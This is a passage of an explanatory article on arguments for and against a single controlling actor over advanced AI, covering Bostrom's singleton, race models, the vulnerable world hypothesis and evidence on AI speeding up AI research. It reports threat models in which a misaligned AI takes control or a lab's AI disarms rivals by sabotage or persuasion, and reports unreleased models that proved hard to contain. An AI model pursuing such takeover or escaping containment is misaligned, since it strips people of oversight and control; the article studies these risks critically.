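# Arguments for a single controlling actor over advanced AI, and the objections to them

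## What a single controlling actor over AI would be

Control over the most advanced artificial intelligence could bring power over everyone who lacks it. Writers on AI governance disagree about whether one actor should hold that control worldwide. Some argue that only a single authority could stop developers from racing each other into a catastrophe. Others reply that such an authority could abuse its position or make mistakes that nobody else could correct. Proposed holders include an AI company, a national government, a coalition of democracies, a world institution and an AI system. The dispute is older than most of the companies that now build leading AI models, and it has its own terminology.

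### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton", the mathematical word for a set with only one member, to mean a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". By his definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

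A state with nuclear weapons can deter attacks on itself, but it is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it cannot set another country's taxes or reliably stop a rival from growing stronger than it is. A singleton's domain must also include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

The definition leaves open who rules and how. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. Another is a friendly superintelligent machine, one far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, provided that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. A human mind copied into a computer and enhanced to the same level would also count if it came to dominate the world.

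His list also includes a form with no ruler, in which a moral code enforces itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. Once enough people and organisations follow it, and can check on each other and punish cheating, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values. The EA Forum's reference entry on the term is similarly broad, requiring humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent, with or without a world government. These cases use the word "agency" very loosely, and the dispute over AI is mostly about the forms that do have a ruler.

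A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and groups with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and Bostrom warns against assuming it would be a vast, rigid bureaucracy. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and so might be almost undetectable in daily life. All these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom says a singleton could still be good, bad or neutral, and LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the reference pages of a forum on rationality and AI, includes the case of one that wipes out civilisation as soon as it takes power.

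### How AI could lead to one

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. Whether either would serve its builders depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably do what its developers or legitimate overseers intend. A company could build a superintelligence to control or protect the world and find that a misaligned system had taken control instead.

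An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results from AI doing AI research. It could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead in technology and other means to dominate the world. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a small lead could grow into a very large one. The top companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. When AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months amounts to much more progress.

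Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. At the ordinary pace of research, the follower lacks three months' worth of improvements. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the follower is still three months behind, but it now lacks what would have been two and a half years' worth of improvements at the old pace. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months, around the time AI matches human AI researchers, would soon have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. She adds that this depends heavily on how much research speeds up. If it only doubled in speed, the three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the old pace, which is a large commercial advantage but probably not enough for world domination.

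An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would still have to use it to become a singleton. In Bostrom's account, it would do so by preventing others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its own security. The actor might choose not to do that, or might settle for a lesser kind of dominance.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

People arguing about "centralised" AI often conflate a singleton, a hegemon, a single national project and a monopoly. These differ in who can still refuse the central actor's orders.

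Under a singleton, nobody can stop the controlling actor, at least on the matters it chooses to control. The clearest AI example is Bostrom's superintelligence, which no government, company or rival AI could switch off or resist.

A hegemon is an actor strong enough to set and enforce rules for the others, who continue to exist as separate powers. Writers who favour such an actor usually mean a *benevolent* hegemon, one said to use its position for the good of all and not mainly for its own. Cotra's essay gives an AI example, although she does not use the word and is arguing against the outcome. She imagines that the leading company's AI has become so much better than everyone else's that no other system can defend against it, so the police and the military have to rely on it. The government keeps its own chain of command but cannot protect the country without that one supplier. This situation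 is close to a singleton. Cotra considers a version in which the company has trained its AI to obey the chief executive, and another in which the company keeps its best AI to itself and develops weapons that threaten the US military. In either version, the surviving powers might not stay separate for long.

A single AI project within one country or bloc is different from a hegemon or a singleton. The United States could, for instance, merge the leading teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into one government programme. That would end the race among those companies, but China's developers would be unaffected. The world would still have several centres of power, and no one actor could override all the others. A national project might later become a hegemon or a singleton, but an argument for merging three American labs does not by itself justify giving one actor control of the world.

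A market monopoly would not by itself make a company a single controlling actor. If one firm sold all the world's commercial AI, it could charge high prices and neglect its customers, but it would still pay taxes and obey court orders, and a competition authority could break it up. The present market is not a monopoly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" that now has to compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They judge that two of these, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Market power would become control of the kind discussed here only if states could not defend themselves without the company's product, which is the situation Cotra fears.

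### Where developers stand in December 2026

No actor is close to controlling the world, and the leading developers are nearly level, at least in the models they have released. On 17 November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in its Intelligence Index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. Three weeks earlier, when the firm introduced the current version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Opus 5.5 led and Google's best model scored only 50.

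Such leads do not last. The news site The Decoder reports that the top place on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median stay was about seven weeks. The margins are small too. Before the November releases, OpenAI's best model scored 166 and Anthropic's scored 164, according to Epoch's Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By comparison, GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5.

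On harder tests, the leading group shrinks to two. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, even though safety filters lowered both scores. Google's best model scored 10.9%, and Kan and colleagues call Google "decisively behind". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both leaders and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

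The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are somewhere between three and eight months behind. The lowest figure is also the newest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and looks up the date on which a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this method, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates are longer:

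- Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January.
- AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks in July. It had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in May that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

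The spread comes partly from comparing different models on different dates and partly from the choice of test. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions and held-out answers in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public; the best models already available to download were 26 points behind. Developers cannot easily train on questions they have never seen, so three months is probably the low end. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average.

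All of these figures describe released models. Madison Mills's Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. One of them, a research version of Claude, helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mills also reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so they are not superintelligent in the sense used above. Some people at the companies and elsewhere in the field are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

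This makes the present balance between labs harder to judge than the rankings suggest. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best models each lab possesses, and nobody can work that out from public scores. Insiders, the executives and staff with privileged access to a lab's most capable systems, know how strong their own models are but may have to guess at a rival's.

Still, no lab has either of Bostrom's two powers. In the past two years, none has stayed ahead of its competitors for more than a few months, and none sets taxes or borders anywhere. The United States, home to all the frontier labs, has not kept Chinese developers from following some months behind.

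### The questions in dispute

Writers on this subject disagree about whether a single actor is needed, or whether several centres of power could prevent a race and a catastrophe through agreements and mutual checks. They also disagree about who the actor would be, if one is needed, and whether anyone could contain its faults, whether abuse of its position, honest error, or lock-in, where nobody can change an arrangement or a set of values for a very long time, or ever.

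Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A person can believe that the world needs a single authority over AI but that no available candidate is fit for the job. The questions are most pressing for a lab that thinks it might be the first to gain such control. To justify taking the position, its leaders would need to show that someone must hold it, that their company is a better choice than the alternatives, and that other people could still stop them if they turned out to be wrong.

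## The argument that only one actor can stop races and catastrophe

The case for a single controlling actor begins with a claim about competition: even careful people will build AI carelessly if they expect someone else to get there first. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several actors can build AI dangerous enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.
2. Each gains by cutting safety, because precautions take time and the prize for finishing first is very large.
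3. They cannot rely on an agreement to slow down, because nobody stands above them who could punish cheating.
4. One failure harms everyone, including the developers who were careful.
5. So the world needs a single enforcer, strong enough to stop any developer from building unsafe AI.

The first four claims describe a serious danger, but they do not show that only a single enforcer could avert it. Showing that would also require an argument that nothing less could change the developers' incentives or make an agreement hold. Many of the works used to support the case for a single enforcer establish less than that, and some acknowledge it.

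### From Hobbes's sovereign to the hegemon

The claim about agreements goes back to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes imagined people living with no government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Anyone with something worth taking must fear attack, and the most reasonable defence is to strike first. Promises do not help, because whoever keeps their side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The "only way" out, he argued, is for everyone to hand their power to one man or assembly that can punish those who break their word.

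Hobbes's claim here that nothing else would work is about individuals. He wrote that kings face each other like gladiators, with weapons pointed and spies at work. But because each king protects his subjects' industry, this rivalry does not cause the misery of life without government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* credits Hobbes with the first argument that a world state is *unnecessary*. It adds that he thought leagues of states were lawful, and useful for as long as they lasted.

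Anyone who applies Hobbes to AI therefore has to explain why developers, or the states behind them, are more like people without a government than like kings. One possible reason is the claim that one failure harms everyone. A strong king could protect his farmers from a neighbour's mistakes, but a government might be unable to protect its citizens from a superintelligence that another country had lost control of.

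In 1946, Albert Einstein reached a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons and called for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. No such government followed, yet as Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), nobody had detonated an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki. This is some evidence that the world can survive without an enforcer, though disagreement among scholars about how much luck was involved weakens it. One estimate Bostrom cites puts the superpowers' chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50%, while other scholars think the risk was always very low.

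Hegemonic stability theory, from the field of international relations, requires less of the central power. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and so long because no country stabilised the world economy. A stabilising country had to keep its markets open to goods that other countries could not sell elsewhere, keep lending in bad times, and provide cash in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. Stability of this kind is a public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it helps to pay. Small countries wait for others to pay, but a dominant one may gain so much that it will bear the cost alone. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) applied similar reasoning to security and the rules between states, and also argued that a hegemon's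 position decays as its costs rise and its rivals catch up.

A dominant state might likewise pay for AI safety research and inspections because it had the most to lose from a catastrophe. The theory gives a reason to think that one strong actor could be enough, but less reason to think that one is necessary. Robert Keohane, who gave the theory its name, argued that cooperation can outlast the hegemon that set it up. Gilpin's point about decay also makes the theory harder to apply to AI, because no lab has stayed ahead for long. A hegemon with such a short lead could not supply anything for long unless it stopped its rivals from catching up, and by then it would be well on the way to becoming a singleton.

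### Bostrom's four coordination problems

Bostrom lists four problems that he says a good type of singleton would solve. He claims only that they "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top level.

Dangerous arms races are one of the four, and he notes that they are costly even when no war follows. Another is extreme inequality, in which a single state, group or person gains a technology such as superintelligence and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources. Bostrom concedes that the winner might then form a singleton, but he thinks that one created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This part of the argument doesn't support a lab that hopes to win the race and then govern well, because it treats a lab with a decisive lead as the danger and calls for an order established before anyone has such a lead.

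Competition can also push a society towards a way of life that nobody wanted. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of farming as an example. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming themselves. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

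The last of the four is a race to colonise space, which Bostrom takes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, colonists settle a star system, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other systems. Whoever arrives first keeps the system. Some colonists may prefer to stay and build something lasting, but others overtake them, and eventually the colonists at the frontier are those who care most about staying in front. At the leading edge, on average, only one of the seeds launched from each system survives to found a new colony. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

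Bostrom presents this as what Hanson's model predicts without a singleton. But Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, and he leaves property rights and other coordination among colonies to future research, so his model cannot show that agreements would fail. A later paper, *Space races*, adds that Hanson's result relies on short journeys and many generations of colonists. With long journeys and few generations, competition has less time to shape colonists' behaviour.

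### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of an AI race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

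A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is 2, the best possible team starts 2 points ahead of the worst, while dropping every precaution gains a team only 1 point.

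Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Setting gain equal to cost gives

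*s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is larger.

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*) whenever µ is less than *en*. More teams raise this chance because each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness as the winner, while the benefit of edging ahead stays the same.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. The equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to the same maximum, where Δ is its lead over the second team. For example, with *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. The second team could draw level only by abandoning all precautions, and it has no incentive to do that. The leader therefore wins, and the chance of disaster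 is 70%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1 and µ is 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The danger rises when teams know where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know has to plan for an average race, but a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Today's leading labs are in something like that leader's position, at least as far as their released models go.

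The result on information may not apply to firms that are trying to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

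Adding teams can lower the risk rather than raise it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 10 and *e* at 1, the formula gives a 1.3% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

A single team would have no rivals to beat, so it would gain nothing by cutting safety and would choose *s* = 1, which makes the chance of disaster zero. This seems to support having one developer, but it depends on the model's assumptions that full precautions always work and that their only drawback is lost speed in the race. A real sole developer might misjudge what is safe, or hurry for money or glory. The model shows how competition can add risk, but it doesn't estimate how much risk would remain without competition.

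The paper's remedies, which include merging teams, sharing technology, building trust and making agreements, are also more modest than a world enforcer. With two teams, public capabilities and µ at 2, halving the enmity between teams (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. A lab that believes it must win because its rivals would be terrible winners has a high *e*, and two labs that believe this about each other are in the most dangerous version of the race.

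### Whether developers really gain by cutting safety

Developers are more tempted to race when they think they would lose more by coming second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-take-all race in which a misaligned AGI would harm the winner as well as the losers. Actors who see second place as an unlimited loss still have reason to drop their safeguards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

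*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory version of the race. In each round, two players choose between safe development, which moves them one step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps and has a higher immediate payoff. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the player who has gone further wins a prize, with some risk of a setback. In the experiment, falling behind drove players towards the unsafe choice. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer the setback, so this setup tests the temptation to catch up, but not how people behave when one failure would ruin both players.

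*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing raises several risks to the racer, that people may overestimate the benefits, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a two-country model. A country that races lowers its safety from 1 to 0.85 in exchange for a better chance of winning. A country that loses safely still keeps 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, countries have little reason to accept the loss of safety, and self-interest can lead both to a moratorium with nobody above them to enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a high shared risk rules out perpetual racing, though a low one sustains it.

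These papers show that the second step in the argument holds only under certain conditions. It is most plausible where coming second looks like total defeat, or where developers underestimate the danger. Underestimating the danger is more worrying, because developers will not slow down for a high risk that they do not recognise.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom extends the argument from AI races to technology in general. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic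 default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade.

The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. States also have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely, with many acting from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

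Bostrom divides the possible vulnerabilities into four types, and gives most of them a memorable example:

- **Easy nukes (Type 1).** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough. He imagines an atomic bomb made from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Safe first strike (Type 2a).** Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
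- **Worse global warming (Type 2b).** A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the total is devastating.
- **Surprising strangelets (Type 0).** A technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead because they wrongly believed it was worth the risk.

He puts a race to superintelligence in the same group as the safe first strike. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He compares this to a hypothetical case in which Manhattan Project scientists calculated a 1% chance that their bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

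Bostrom thinks restricting technology and changing people's motives both have limited promise. He puts more weight on two other remedies, preventive policing and global governance. His extreme example of policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. Monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world GDP. Global governance would mean being able to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to cheat or to stay out of an agreement.

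If only a few states and companies can build dangerous AI, international governance is the remedy that matters, since a state that polices its own citizens perfectly can still race its neighbours. Policing becomes important once the technology spreads. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands could be available to download within a year of its first release. An enforcer that controlled only the leading labs would then fail. To succeed, it would have to monitor a very large number of computers.

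Bostrom argues that the world needs both remedies for a *general* ability to protect itself, and that together they would suffice against most vulnerabilities. They would not protect against every hidden danger, because a world authority could make the same wrong calculation as anyone else. In his account, either a dominant superpower or a set of strong multilateral institutions could do the governing, so a single power is not required. He does not judge whether either arrangement would be desirable overall. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable, and warns against relying too much on governance.

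### Five developers or one

The risk of catastrophe might grow with the number of developers, because any one of them could cause it. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a worldwide disaster. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% with one developer (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 39% with five (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

The result depends heavily on two assumptions, that the failures are independent and that every developer takes equal care. The following table changes them one at a time:

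| Case | Chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|
| One developer, 1% a year | 10% |
| Five independent developers, 1% a year each | 39% |
| Five developers that always fail together, 1% a year | 10% |
| Five independent developers, racing raises the risk to 2% each | 64% |
| Five independent developers, safety rules cut the risk to 0.2% each | 10% |
| One careless developer, 5% a year | 40% |

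Real developers' failures are partly correlated. If they all train their models in similar ways, a flaw in the method could affect all of them, so closing four of the five would remove less risk than the simple calculation suggests. The assumption of equal care is just as doubtful. The race model gives a reason to expect a sole developer to be more careful, but without rivals or outside critics it could also be less careful. If its risk were 5% a year, it would be as dangerous as the five developers it replaced.

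Good rules for five developers can also reduce the risk as much as leaving only one. And the sum counts organisations, when the danger may come from the number of risky projects. A merged company that ran all five of the old projects might have changed very little. (Bostrom describes a related effect, the unilateralist's curse, in which a group is more likely to take an unwise step if any member can take it alone.)

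The calculation also assumes that the number of developers stays at one for ten years, so somebody has to stop every newcomer. A government or an international body could do this instead of the developer, by licensing one lab and shutting down the others. The lab would then have a monopoly on development without having control of the world.

### Whether anything else would do

Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not require a ruler, so it could include a system of treaties strong enough to bind every state. Under this broad definition, the claim that only a singleton can reliably solve global coordination problems is nearly a tautology, because almost anything that solved them would count as one. This does not support any particular lab or government that wants to be in charge. If "one actor" means an identifiable ruler, the claim is empirical, and its supporters need evidence that other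 arrangements would fail.

Assadi writes that a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure from deciding the future, and he finds it hard to see what else could. He is writing about competition in general, but the last possibility also bears directly on AI accidents. If well-defended countries could withstand a reckless developer's failure, one failure would no longer harm everyone, and those countries would not need an enforcer to protect them.

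Voluntary agreements have a mixed record. Bostrom's main evidence against relying on them is nuclear disarmament. The superpowers built up some 70,000 warheads at the peak, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arsenals. Everyone accepted that the threat was real, yet decades of effort produced only limited reductions. He also mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol, which curbed the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. AI probably resembles nuclear weapons more than it resembles those chemicals, because it has great military value and states will not give it up easily. But even the nuclear case was a partial success. Only nine states have the bomb, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for this.

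His best argument for strong central power is that states can take decades to negotiate an agreement but may have far less warning of a dangerous technology. A dominant actor could impose a solution faster, but only if it was already dominant when the danger appeared. This is a good reason to build the power to enforce AI rules early, but it leaves open who should have that power, since a treaty body with inspectors could also be set up in advance.

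The argument is also difficult for a lab to use, because the enforcer is supposed to stop anyone from rushing to build dangerous AI, and a lab that tries to become the enforcer by building superintelligence first is itself rushing to build it.

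## The argument that someone will hold the position anyway

A lab that joins the race to end it can defend itself by saying that somebody will win whether or not it takes part. On this view, AI speeds up AI research, so the first project to automate that research will pull far ahead and could use its lead to keep everyone else behind. A careful lab should therefore try to win, because staying out would leave the position to someone less careful.

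A lab and its insiders can use this argument more easily than the previous one, because they only have to believe that they would be better than whoever would win in their place. They do not have to show that the world needs a single controlling actor, or even that they would be a good one. But the argument depends on a forecast that someone is likely to gain the position, since otherwise the lab has no worse actor to keep out of it.

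### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom made the most general version of the forecast in 2005. His "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, with a single agency at the top, and he thought it more likely true than not. He pointed to a long historical trend. People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton.

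Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might help a singleton to form, while cryptography might hinder the kinds that rely on strong central control. A catastrophe could also build support for one, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Bostrom allows that if a singleton would do more harm than good, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

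The trend is weak evidence about what an AI lab should do this decade. It spans thousands of years and has had large reversals, such as the breakup of empires and the growth of the United Nations from 51 member states to 193. Its latest stage consists mostly of bodies that states joined by agreement, which is at least as much evidence for a future federation as for a conqueror. A democratic world republic would count as a singleton, so a lab could accept the whole hypothesis and still have no reason to think a company will rule.

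### How a short lead could become dominance

The case for a company depends on the mechanism Cotra described in June, in which a lead of a few months grows into a large gap in capability once AI accelerates research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. Suppose the two normally contribute equally. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times as much labour (3²). Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates four to nine times. Keeping up the faster pace takes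 more labour because the easy ideas run out sooner, so she guesses that the figure today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Better models should then speed up researchers further, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In her own model, though, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles overall progress. Experts disagreed about this before the recent evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expected rapid acceleration and others who saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

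A very capable AI would make its owner a ruler only if it obeyed its owner. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note, explains how the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. If alignment works, somebody has to decide what the AI is aligned to. The obvious answer is to give the project's governing board the final say, including when the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. By default, the board would then control that AI and its successors.

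After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project would have a decisive strategic advantage unless others restrained it quickly. Forethought suggests the project might raise an army very rapidly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop rival superintelligences by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project could also give power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, but that would be its own choice, and for a time it would decide what happened to the world.

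This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it shows how people who never wanted to rule could gain the power to do so. Even so, Forethought calls it only one possibility. Progress might slow and let competitors catch up, a misaligned AI might take over, or governments might coordinate a response. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says only that the evidence cannot rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated one.

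Forethought also thinks a private company is less likely to reach this position than a government or a group of governments. A company's government starts with far more hard power than the company does, and it can monitor the company and seize it once the danger is clear. If a lab won the race, its government might therefore end up holding the position, and "better us than them" would then be a claim about states rather than labs.

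### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

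Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

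These speeds are well short of what the dominance scenario needs. The table shows what a three-month lead would be worth if the leader and the follower both moved at the faster pace:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Three-month lead, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 5.7 |
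| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 8.7 |

Even the largest of these leads would probably leave rivals and governments time to respond. The argument holds only if the acceleration continues, and does so more for one lab than for the rest.

Little public evidence suggests that the second condition is met. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, it would by now have gained on OpenAI by about a year of progress at the old pace. Yet the two companies' released models are nearly level. Either OpenAI has sped up too, or much of Anthropic's gain is in models it has not released. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model with no lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. In *dprkay's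 Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data well.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it also means that a leading lab's discoveries could help bring about the AI that, according to this argument, will arrive whatever the lab does.

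Anthropic's formal threshold for AI having "dramatically accelerated" progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the findings show that the company has already crossed it. A few days before her essay, Anthropic said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

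### Pivotal acts

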